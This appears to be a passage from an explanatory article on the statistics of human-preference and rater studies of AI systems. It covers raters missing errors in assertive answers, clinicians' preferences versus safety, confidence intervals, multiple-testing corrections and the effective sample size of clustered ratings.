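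Even a few planted answers can help researchers spot unreliable ratings. If raters flag wrong answers hardly more often than right ones, their accuracy scores are weak evidence of accuracy, and the researchers should have experts check the facts instead.

It is better to collect preferences before asking people to look for errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had one group check answers for a list of errors before giving an overall score, while another group only gave the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error on the list. Checking for errors may make people better judges, but their scores then no longer measure what they would have preferred without being told to check.

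### Assertive answers and Stack Overflow

The same 2023 paper's experiments on assertive tone are an early example of tone reversing a result. The researchers told language models to answer some requests cautiously and others assertively. Paid workers, who were instructed to look facts up, marked the answers that contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

| Models' instructions | Answers workers marked as wrong | Answers researchers found to be wrong |
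|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers thought the cautious answers contained the most errors, while the researchers found the most in the assertive ones. If the sample was typical, the workers caught at most 9% (2.2/24.6) of the errors in assertive answers, even if every error they reported was real. They could have caught as many as 57% of those in cautious answers.

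The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These numbers are too small to rule out chance as the reason the assertive answers were less accurate. The evidence that workers missed many errors is much stronger. The instructions also changed more than the tone. For example, cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

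Park and colleagues later isolated tone better by changing only words such as "might" or "definitely". Workers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hesitant wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures seem to include explanations without errors, because workers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding errors. Tone did have an effect, but a much smaller one than the 2023 results might suggest.

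Another early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), first appeared in 2023. It gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, producing 56 pairs of ratings.

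The programmers failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When asked why they had believed wrong answers, seven of the twelve mentioned the clear and thorough explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

How to interpret the 77% depends on how many of ChatGPT's answers in these comparisons were wrong. If 77% were wrong, the programmers were as likely to prefer a wrong ChatGPT answer as a right one. If 90% were wrong, they were more likely to prefer a right one. Overall, they preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They also identified the ChatGPT answer about 81% of the time, so some may have chosen partly by whether a person or a machine wrote the answer.

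The study had twelve participants and used a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often programmers would miss errors today. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, and programmers could miss a larger share of them.

### "Preferred, Not Safer"

Clinicians should be better than most people at spotting medical errors. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (August 2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues asked whether the answers clinicians prefer are also safer. They used data from an online platform where at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries had compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written each answer. The clinicians made 26,804 comparisons across 9,236 different prompts, which ranged from short questions to detailed descriptions of patients.

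The clinicians also scored answers on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, on this scale:

- −2: severe failure, dangerous or seriously misleading
- −1: notable problems that could mislead or leave out something important
- 0: mixed
- +1: generally good, with minor problems
- +2: strong

Elhassan and colleagues counted any score of −1 or −2 as a failure. The table ranks twelve of the models by a preference score based on each model's wins and losses. A higher score means clinicians preferred the model's answers more. Some of the models had to interpret an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from an image.

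| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
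| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures (18.0%), and the second least preferred had one of the lowest. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, and they emphasise the gap between GPT-OSS and the "more conservative" Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.2%). But these were the two most preferred models, and the confidence intervals for their preference scores overlapped. The clinicians' preferences did not separate the two models even though GPT-OSS failed much more often, which is a weaker finding than clinicians preferring a dangerous model to a safe one.

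#### Different models, different questions

The models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians rated 86.9% of the answers about ECGs as accuracy failures, but only 0.3% of the answers about endocrinology (hormones). All five models tested on ECGs had accuracy failure rates above 26%, and no other model's rate exceeded 18.4%. A model might therefore have a high failure rate mainly because it answered harder questions.

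Preference scores avoid some of this problem, because both models in a comparison answer the same question. But a model that reads ECGs badly can still be preferred if the other model reads them worse. A model could therefore have both a high preference score and a high failure rate, even if clinicians always chose the safer answer.

Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions differed and warn against using the table to rank models by safety. They are not always this careful. They write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the four most preferred models all averaged between 0.82 and 1.33. One of their charts gives a correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and harmlessness failures, but the figures in the table give about 0.07, or almost no relationship.

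#### Comparisons by the same clinician

The best evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers to the same question and scored both. The last three columns show how the preferred answer's score compared with the other's.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
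| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer scored no higher on accuracy in 39.0% of comparisons, but in nearly all of these the two answers scored the same. If both answers get +2 for accuracy, a clinician has to choose for some other reason, and choosing the clearer one does not make a patient less safe. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on any of the four criteria, and in most of these, too, the clinician may have thought the two answers equally safe.

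When a clinician gave the two answers different accuracy scores, the preferred answer had the higher score about 97% of the time (61.0 out of 63.1). For harmlessness, the figure was 93%. By this measure, clinicians' preferences closely matched their accuracy and harmlessness scores.

Preference may follow accuracy less closely than these figures suggest, because the same person gave both the scores and the preference. Clinicians who liked an answer may have scored it higher on everything, which is known as the halo effect. A clinician who missed a wrong dose could also have preferred that answer and given it +2 for accuracy. The 2.1% measures how often clinicians' preferences contradicted their own scores, which isn't the same as how often they preferred the less accurate answer. The three doctors in Hanover nearly always preferred the same answers but disagreed about which contained errors,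 which shows that preferences and judgments of accuracy can differ.

Researchers could get a better estimate by having a second group of clinicians, who have not seen the first group's preferences, check each answer for accuracy. They could also plant errors in the answers to see how many the first group misses.

#### What counts as a surface feature

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features of the answers predicted which one a clinician would prefer. They measured the fit with pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

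| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

They call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. But judging completeness takes medical knowledge, so it is not a surface feature in the usual sense. An answer that recommends a drug without mentioning a dangerous interaction is incomplete, and a clinician who rejects it for that reason is protecting the patient. Clarity can also affect safety if a confusing answer leads someone to take the wrong dose. Only length can be judged without reading the content, and the published results do not show how well it predicts preference by itself.

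Most of what either group of features explains, the other explains as well. Accuracy and harmlessness alone give a fit of 0.551, and adding length, clarity and completeness improves it by 0.18, to 0.731. Length, clarity and completeness alone give a fit of 0.588, and adding accuracy and harmlessness improves it by 0.14. If the two groups were unrelated, using both should have given a much better fit than 0.731. The difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is too small to show that clinicians care more about appearance than about safety.

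Some evidence suggests that answer length matters. Preferred answers were longer on average, and longer answers had more accuracy failures than shorter ones (49.6% against 24.1%). The models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62), but not when they were long (0.01). Clinicians may find long answers harder to check, or may be impressed by their detail. But difficult cases probably get longer answers, so the difficulty of the questions could explain at least some of this pattern.

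Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting failure rates separately from preferences. This is good advice even if their explanation is wrong, because a model can win many comparisons and still be unsafe to use.

### Wording a correction

Even an accurate answer can leave people with false beliefs. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested how people respond when a model corrects a false statement. The 300 participants, who spoke English, German or Chinese, read answers to a student who was studying for an exam, had mentioned something false and wanted further reading. Before and after each answer, they rated the accuracy of the student's statement from 1 to 5.

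Participants saw one of four types of answer:

- a direct correction, such as saying that the statement "is false"
- an indirect correction, such as calling it an oversimplification
- praise or agreement followed by an indirect correction
- praise or agreement with no correction.

Among English and German speakers, only direct corrections reliably reduced belief in the false statements. After direct corrections, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in only 47% of their final ratings, and German speakers in 44%. After indirect corrections, both groups did so in 29%. Many participants may have missed the correction because the answers were long and technical. Answers to requests like these averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines cast doubt on the statement.

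Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only praise or agreement followed by an indirect correction significantly changed beliefs. This could reflect a cultural difference in how people express disagreement. However, the Chinese speakers also had more education than the other groups. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 25 people in each language saw each type of answer. The answers were also real ones from several models, so they may have differed in more than how they worded the correction.

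The experiment did not measure which type of answer people preferred. If raters like tactful answers, indirect corrections would score well in a preference study. They could also pass an accuracy check, because "this is an oversimplification" may be true. To find out whether readers learned that the statement was false, researchers would need to ask them afterwards.

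## What a few dozen questions can show

Even if raters caught every error, they would still be judging only a sample of the questions people ask. The invented study has 30 questions of each type, and a different 30 might have favoured the other system.

### From a score to a range

Suppose most of the ten raters prefer A's answer on 18 of the 30 questions of professional judgement, and most prefer B's on the other 12. A is then ahead on 60% of the questions. The researchers want to know what this percentage would be across all the questions of this kind they could have asked.

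The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which A is ahead, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 30, the interval is (0.664 ± 0.187)/1.128, or about 42% to 75%. A might be ahead on three quarters of such questions, or B might be ahead on most of them.

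The interval contains every true share that is within 1.96 standard errors of the 60% result. At the lower end, a true share of 42.3% has a standard error of 9.0 percentage points, which puts 60% 1.96 standard errors above it. At the upper end, a true share of 75.4% has a standard error of 7.9 points, which puts 60% 1.96 standard errors below it.

A would have to be ahead on at least 21 of the 30 questions for the interval to exclude 50%. If A were really ahead on 60% of all such questions, only about 18% of studies this size would get that result. A would have to be ahead on about 75% of all such questions for 80% of studies to get it.

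These figures are calculated as if the researchers picked their questions at random from a larger collection. In practice, researchers often write the questions themselves, and no formula can correct for a set that happens to suit one system.

### Which interval to use

The usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side of the result, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval and others with few questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of right-or-wrong results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which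 repeatedly draws new samples from the data to see how much the result varies, also contained it too rarely.

The usual interval fails most obviously when a system answers every question correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 correct answers proved that the system never makes mistakes. In real results from a 20-question test, Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this and others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

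For a single system's score, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each possible score is, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 18 questions out of 30 give an interval of 42% to 75%, the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian method also gives a probability of about 86% that A is ahead on more than half of such questions. Someone who expected the two systems to be nearly equal would use a different prior and get a lower probability.

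Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for comparing two systems and for questions that come in groups, such as several about the same passage. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups gave intervals of the right width for every number of questions.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran similar simulations and drew small samples from the results of large real tests. The table shows how often 95% intervals for right-or-wrong results contained the true value with 30 questions.

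| Interval | Simulated results | Real results |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Usual | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Bootstrap | 79.7% | 90.9% |

The simulations included systems with accuracies as low as 2% and as high as 98%. A system with 2% accuracy gets all 30 questions wrong in 55% of samples, and the usual interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. The choice of interval matters much less when the result is closer to 50%. For 18 correct answers out of 30, the usual interval is 42% to 78%, only slightly different from Wilson's.

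Arawjo prefers an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval, to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for comparing two systems that answered the same right-or-wrong questions. In the worst simulated case, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and the Bayesian interval 89.0%. On average, both contained it more than 97% of the time, so either would do for a small study.

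Researchers can also misuse a good interval. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on language tasks. Because each task had only 20 to 50 items, it used Wilson intervals for people's classification accuracy. It counted a model as significantly different from people if the model's score fell outside that interval. This treats the model's score as exact, although it would also change with a different set of items.

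### No serious errors in 30 answers

Suppose that experts check A's 30 answers to the questions of professional judgement and find no serious errors. If a share *e* of all A's answers to such questions contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 30 would be (1 − *e*)³⁰. At an error rate of 5%, this chance is 21%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. The chance falls to 5% at an error rate of 9.5%.

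The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that A's rate of serious errors is below 9.5%. If the rate were just under that, about 95 of every 1,000 people who asked A such a question would get an answer with a serious error.

The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the upper limit: 3/*n*, or 10% here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30. To lower the limit to 1%, the experts would have to check about 300 answers without finding a serious error. Researchers who want more than 95% confidence can use the exact formula instead, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests for small medical trials. With 99% confidence, the limit for 30 answers rises to 14%.

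The same guide to medical harms advises researchers to check how thoroughly anyone looked for problems. If the experts detect only 60% of serious errors and never flag a correct answer, the 95% limit rises from 9.5% to 9.5%/0.60, or about 16%.

Finding no serious errors in A's answers also wouldn't prove much about how A compares with B. Suppose the experts find none in A's 30 answers but find serious errors in three of B's answers to the same questions. If the two systems were equally likely to make each of these errors, all three would come from the same system 25% of the time. With no errors from A, B would need six for the difference to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.03).

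### Comparing two types of question

Counting the questions on which A is ahead treats a 6–4 split between raters the same as a 10–0 one. To account for the size of the split, researchers can calculate the share of raters who prefer A on each question and average these shares across the 30 questions.

Suppose the shares vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.28. This figure combines real differences between questions with the luck of which ten raters saw each one, which takes a further calculation to separate. But it is enough to show how large a difference between two question types the study could detect:

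| | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for one question type | 28/√30 | 5.1 |
| Standard error for a difference between two types | √(5.1² + 5.1²) | 7.2 |
| Smallest difference that is significant | 1.96 × 7.2 | 14 |
| True difference that the study would detect 80% of the time | (1.96 + 0.84) × 7.2 | 20 |

The last two figures differ because study results vary by chance around the true difference. If the true difference were exactly 14 points, about half of all studies would measure a smaller one, which would not be statistically significant. The true difference has to be about 20 points for 80% of studies to measure at least 14.

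If raters really preferred A in 65% of comparisons on opinion questions and 50% on factual ones, the study would fail to detect that 15-point difference about 45% of the time, even though many people would consider it important.

Suppose the study finds a difference of 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 26. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But it also includes very large differences, so the study doesn't show that A does equally well on both types of question.

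To show that the two win rates are about equal, the researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If they chose 10 points, a study of this size could not show this, because the interval would run from −14 to 14 points even if the study found no difference.

Testing each question type separately can also mislead. Suppose A's win rate is 61% on professional judgement and 57% on opinion, each with a standard error of 5.1 points. The first is significantly different from 50% (*p* = 0.03) and the second is not (*p* = 0.17). But the two win rates differ by only four points, with a standard error of 7.2, so these results don't show that raters' preference for A depends on the question type.

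### Nine tests

Suppose that raters also say which answer in each pair is more accurate and which is clearer. With three question types, the researchers now have nine win rates to test against 50%. If there were no real preferences, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result that is due to luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

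The real chance is probably lower, because the same raters make all three judgements and the halo effect makes them similar. If the three judgements were always identical, there would effectively be only three tests, and the chance would be 14%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With nine tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.0056. In the invented study, A's win rate would then need to reach about 64%, instead of 60%, to be significant. This makes false positives rarer, but the study is also more likely to miss real preferences.

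Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep false positives to an average of at most 5% of the significant results. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than *k* × 0.05/9, and counts the *k* results with the smallest p-values as significant.

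For example, suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.015, and the other six are above 0.05. Only 0.004 is significant under Bonferroni. Under Holm, 0.006 is also significant, because it is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. All three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.015 is below 3 × 0.05/9 = 0.0167. Researchers should choose a method before they see the p-values, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the most significant results.

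They also need to count every test they ran, including those they leave out of the paper. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and each would have been significant if tested alone.

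Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores. Question-by-question results would have allowed a more sensitive test, which might have found some of those three gaps significant. Even so, 14,042 questions left doubt about gaps of around one point, and a study with 30 questions could not reliably detect differences that small.

Comparing many options on few questions can lead people to choose the wrong one. Arawjo tested eight versions of the instructions for a small model that sorted customer support messages into categories, and found which version scored highest on all 120 messages. He then repeatedly drew 20 of those messages at random. In 43% of the draws, the version that scored highest on the 20 messages was not the best on all 120.

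Eight versions make 28 pairs to compare. After a correction for multiple tests, only 3% of 20-message samples showed that the worst version was worse than the others, compared with 97% of 80-message samples. If no message was repeated within a sample, each sample of 80 contained two thirds of the full set, so a test on 80 new messages would probably be less reliable.

### Significant results that are too large

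A significant estimate can be misleading even if the study corrects for multiple tests. Suppose the true difference between A's win rates on two question types is 5 points. In the invented study, an estimated difference is significant only if it is at least 14 points in either direction. Any significant estimate would therefore be at least 2.8 times the true difference or have the wrong sign.

The table shows what would happen if many research teams ran the same study with new questions.

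| True difference (points) | Studies with a significant result | Average size of significant estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 18 |
| 10 | 28% | 19 |
| 20 | 79% | 23 |
| 30 | 99% | 30 |

The average significant estimate is almost the same whether the true difference is 5 points or 10. So a reader who knows only that a study found a significant difference of 18 points learns little about whether the true difference is closer to 5 or 10.

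The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. When the true difference is 5 points, about 4% of the significant results have the wrong sign. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains how researchers can estimate both risks by first deciding what size of effect is plausible. They might base this on earlier studies, but if journals mostly published the significant results, the effects reported in those studies are probably too large as well.

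*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* attributes only part of the exaggeration to the selection of significant results. In its example, significant results from a study with 10% power exaggerate the true effect by a factor of about 3.5 on average. The factor is still 1.4 when the non-significant results are included, because the calculation ignores signs and counts an estimate of −8 the same as one of +8.

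In the invented study, all the estimates together average exactly 5 points if they keep their signs, and the significant ones average about 16. Selecting only the significant estimates therefore raises the average by about 11 points.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting every difference they planned to examine, with its confidence interval, whether or not it is significant. If a small study reports only its significant results, the true differences are probably smaller than the reported ones.

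### "Tie or prefer"

A result can also be highly significant because the researchers chose an easy comparison. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, wanted to make AI assistants on devices such as smartwatches respond faster. In their system, a tiny model on the device writes the first eight words of an answer immediately, and a large model on a remote server finishes it. They hoped people would find the combined answers as good as the large model's own.

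Fifteen people each judged answers to ten queries, with the two answers in random order, and could call a tie. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the combined answer | 42 | 28.0% |
| Preferred the large model's answer | 34 | 22.7% |
| Tie | 74 | 49.3% |

Cheng and colleagues added the ties to the preferences for their own system, which gave a "tie-or-prefer" rate of 77.3%, significantly above 50% (*p* < 0.001). But the large model's tie-or-prefer rate was 72.0%, also significantly above 50%. Because ties count for both systems, each was rated at least as good as the other in most judgements.

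A tie-or-prefer rate above 50% means only that people preferred the rival's answer less than half the time. A much worse system could pass this test. If there had still been 74 ties, but people had preferred the combined answer only 16 times and the large model's 60 times, the rate would have been 90 out of 150, or 60%, still significantly above 50% (*p* = 0.02).

Among the 76 judgements that were not ties, people preferred the combined answer 42 times, or 55%. The Wilson interval is 44% to 66%, so the study doesn't show which system people prefer. (It should be somewhat wider, because each person made ten judgements.)

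The ties are useful evidence because the aim was for people not to notice a difference. A fairer analysis would take the share of all judgements that favoured the combined system (28.0%) and subtract the share that favoured the large model (22.7%). The difference is 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 17, again treating the judgements as independent. If Cheng and colleagues had decided beforehand that a deficit of up to 10 points was acceptable, they could have concluded that their system was good enough. They describe the result as evidence of "practical acceptability and competitiveness" and do not claim that people preferred their system. That conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between the shares supports it much better than the test against 50% does.

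## Why hundreds of ratings are not hundreds of independent observations

In the invented study, the 300 comparisons on professional judgement cover only 30 questions, because ten raters read the same two answers to each question. If A's answer about the patent is muddled, A will probably lose most of those ten comparisons, and someone who knew the first nine results could make a good guess at the tenth. The tenth comparison therefore adds less information than one on a new question would.

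Comparisons by the same rater also resemble each other. A rater who likes short answers will tend to prefer the system with shorter answers on all five questions they see. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) imagine a company that tests two cat foods for 28 days, serving one each morning and the other each evening. A test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09. But if only seven cats ate the 56 meals, the company has learned about the tastes of just those seven, and one or two fussy cats could account for the difference.

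### Three sources of variation

If researchers repeated the study with new questions and new raters, the win rate would change for three reasons, and each adds a term to its variance (the square of its standard error):

variance of the win rate = question variance / number of questions + rater variance / number of raters + remainder / number of comparisons

Question variance measures how much A's win rate would differ between questions if a very large number of raters judged each one. Averaging over independent questions divides this variance by the number of questions.

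Rater variance measures how much A's win rate would differ between raters if each judged a huge number of questions. The formula divides this variance by the number of raters because the study averages over them.

The remainder is everything else, such as one rater's dislike of one phrase or a careless click. It differs in every comparison, so the formula divides it by the number of comparisons.

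Suppose raters prefer A in 180 of the 300 comparisons on professional judgement, a win rate of 60%, and the three variances are 0.06, 0.012 and 0.168. The question variance of 0.06 gives a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so A might typically win 84% of comparisons on one question and 36% on another. Raters vary less than questions, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
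|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.06 | 30 | 0.00200 |
| Raters | 0.012 | 60 | 0.00020 |
| Remainder | 0.168 | 300 | 0.00056 |
| Total | 0.24 | | 0.00276 |

The standard error is √0.00276, or 5.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 49.7% to 70.3%.

A naive calculation treats all 300 comparisons as independent and divides the whole variance of a single comparison, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, by 300. This gives a standard error of 2.8 points, an interval of 54.5% to 65.5%, and a p-value of about 0.0004, compared with 0.06 using the correct standard error. The naive calculation is wrong mainly because it divides the question variance by 300, as if every comparison were about a new question.

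With unlimited raters, the second and third terms would disappear but the first would stay the same, leaving a standard error of √0.002, or 4.5 points. This limit matters when researchers decide how to spend their budget.

The earlier standard error of 5.1 points came from the spread of A's results across the 30 questions. It was nearly right because the calculation treated each question as one observation, but slightly too small because it ignored that the same people had rated several questions.

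### Estimating the variances

Researchers can estimate the question and rater variances by counting how often pairs of comparisons favour the same system. If A wins 60% of comparisons, two comparisons that share no question or rater will both favour A 36% of the time and both favour B 16% of the time, so they will match 52% of the time.

| Pair of comparisons | Favour the same system | Calculation | Variance |
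|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, different raters | 52% | | |
| Same question, different raters | 64% | (0.64 − 0.52)/2 | 0.06 (questions) |
| Different questions, same rater | 54.4% | (0.544 − 0.52)/2 | 0.012 (raters) |

The true standard error is nearly twice the one calculated by treating every rating as independent, mostly because raters who judge the same question tend to give similar ratings. This tendency is modest, and these raters still disagree more than a third of the time.

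### What 300 comparisons are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the actual ratings. For these 300 comparisons, it is 0.24/0.00276, or about 87 comparisons with a different rater and a different question for each.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the loss of precision with a number called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula for one kind of group:

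design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n̄* − 1)

Here *n̄* is the average number of observations in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between observations in the same group. In the invented study, the correlation is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25 for comparisons on the same question and 0.012/0.24 = 0.05 for comparisons by the same rater. Each question has ten comparisons and each rater makes five, so the design effect for both kinds of group together is 1 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 4 = 3.45. Dividing the 300 comparisons by 3.45 gives 87 again.

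The loss can be far greater when language models do the rating. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when a model rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and its instructions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that even nine models from seven families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, because they tended to make mistakes on the same items. By Kish's formula, an average correlation of around 0.4 between the models' errors is enough to reduce nine votes to about two.

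High agreement can also be misleading. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) used simulated data in which language models scored English learners' written requests for politeness and suitability. When one model scored the requests five times with the same instructions, its scores agreed almost perfectly, with a median alpha of 0.93. But a measure of how well a single score would generalize to other models and instructions was only 0.74. Averaging the five repeated scores raised this to 0.78, while averaging one score from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

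### Which questions the claim is about

The right standard error depends on what the researchers want to claim. Suppose a company's chatbot will only answer the same 30 questions, using stored answers. The company doesn't need to know about other questions, so it can leave out the question term. The standard error is then √(0.0002 + 0.00056), or 2.8 points.

| Claim about the 60% win rate | Terms included | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
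|---|---|---|---|
| Similar raters would prefer A's answers to these 30 questions | Raters, remainder | 2.8 | 54.6% to 65.4% |
| These 60 raters would prefer A's answers to similar questions | Questions, remainder | 5.1 | 50.1% to 69.9% |
| Similar raters would prefer A's answers to similar questions | All three | 5.3 | 49.7% to 70.3% |

The claim that these raters preferred A in 180 of these 300 comparisons needs no confidence interval, because it describes what happened.

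The first row's standard error happens to be almost the same as the naive one, so the naive calculation would give roughly the right interval for the company. That interval would be wrong for anyone who wanted to ask the chatbot something else. Even for the company, it would hold only if the company kept using the stored answers, because A might give a worse answer if asked the same question again.

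Statisticians call the questions a fixed factor if they are the only ones of interest, and a random factor if they stand for a larger set. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the difference with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging study. The first describes a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second describes one that responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but it needs an analysis that allows for differences among nouns.

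The choice can make a large difference with real data. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) compared language models' average scores across several languages. When the analysis treated those languages as a sample of the ones people might use, the standard errors rose considerably and many of the gaps between models became less convincing.

### From Clark to Judd, Westfall and Kenny

Psychologists worked out most of this argument while studying words. In a typical experiment, a few dozen people responded to a few dozen words, and the researchers averaged each person's responses before running a statistical test. This method accounted for differences between people but not between words.

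*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces criticism of this practice to a 1964 paper by Edmund Coleman, but Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) had more influence. Clark argued that words differ from one another, just as people do. If the nouns in an experiment happen to be unusually familiar, people may respond to them faster than to the verbs, and testing more people on the same words will only make a false conclusion about nouns in general look more certain.

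Clark proposed a test that allowed for variation both between people and between words. Many researchers thought it too cautious, and the usual practice became to run two tests, one on each person's average and one on each word's average, and accept a result if both were significant. Simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) showed that either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Barr and colleagues found that even requiring both tests to be significant produces too many false positives when effects vary a lot between people and between words.

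Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Researchers in that field might show people photographs of a few Black and white faces and then draw conclusions about race, although different faces could have given a different result. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), suggests that many failures to repeat published findings have this cause.

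Questions in a rating study have the same role as the words in Clark's argument. A win rate of 60% on 30 questions may depend on which questions the researchers happened to write.

### The objection that nobody draws questions at random

Like the Wilson interval, the formula treats hand-picked questions as a random sample. Simonsohn complains that papers on this subject pay little attention to how researchers choose their materials, and implicitly assume that any set is random or representative. If researchers did not draw the questions at random, calculating a standard error may seem pointless.

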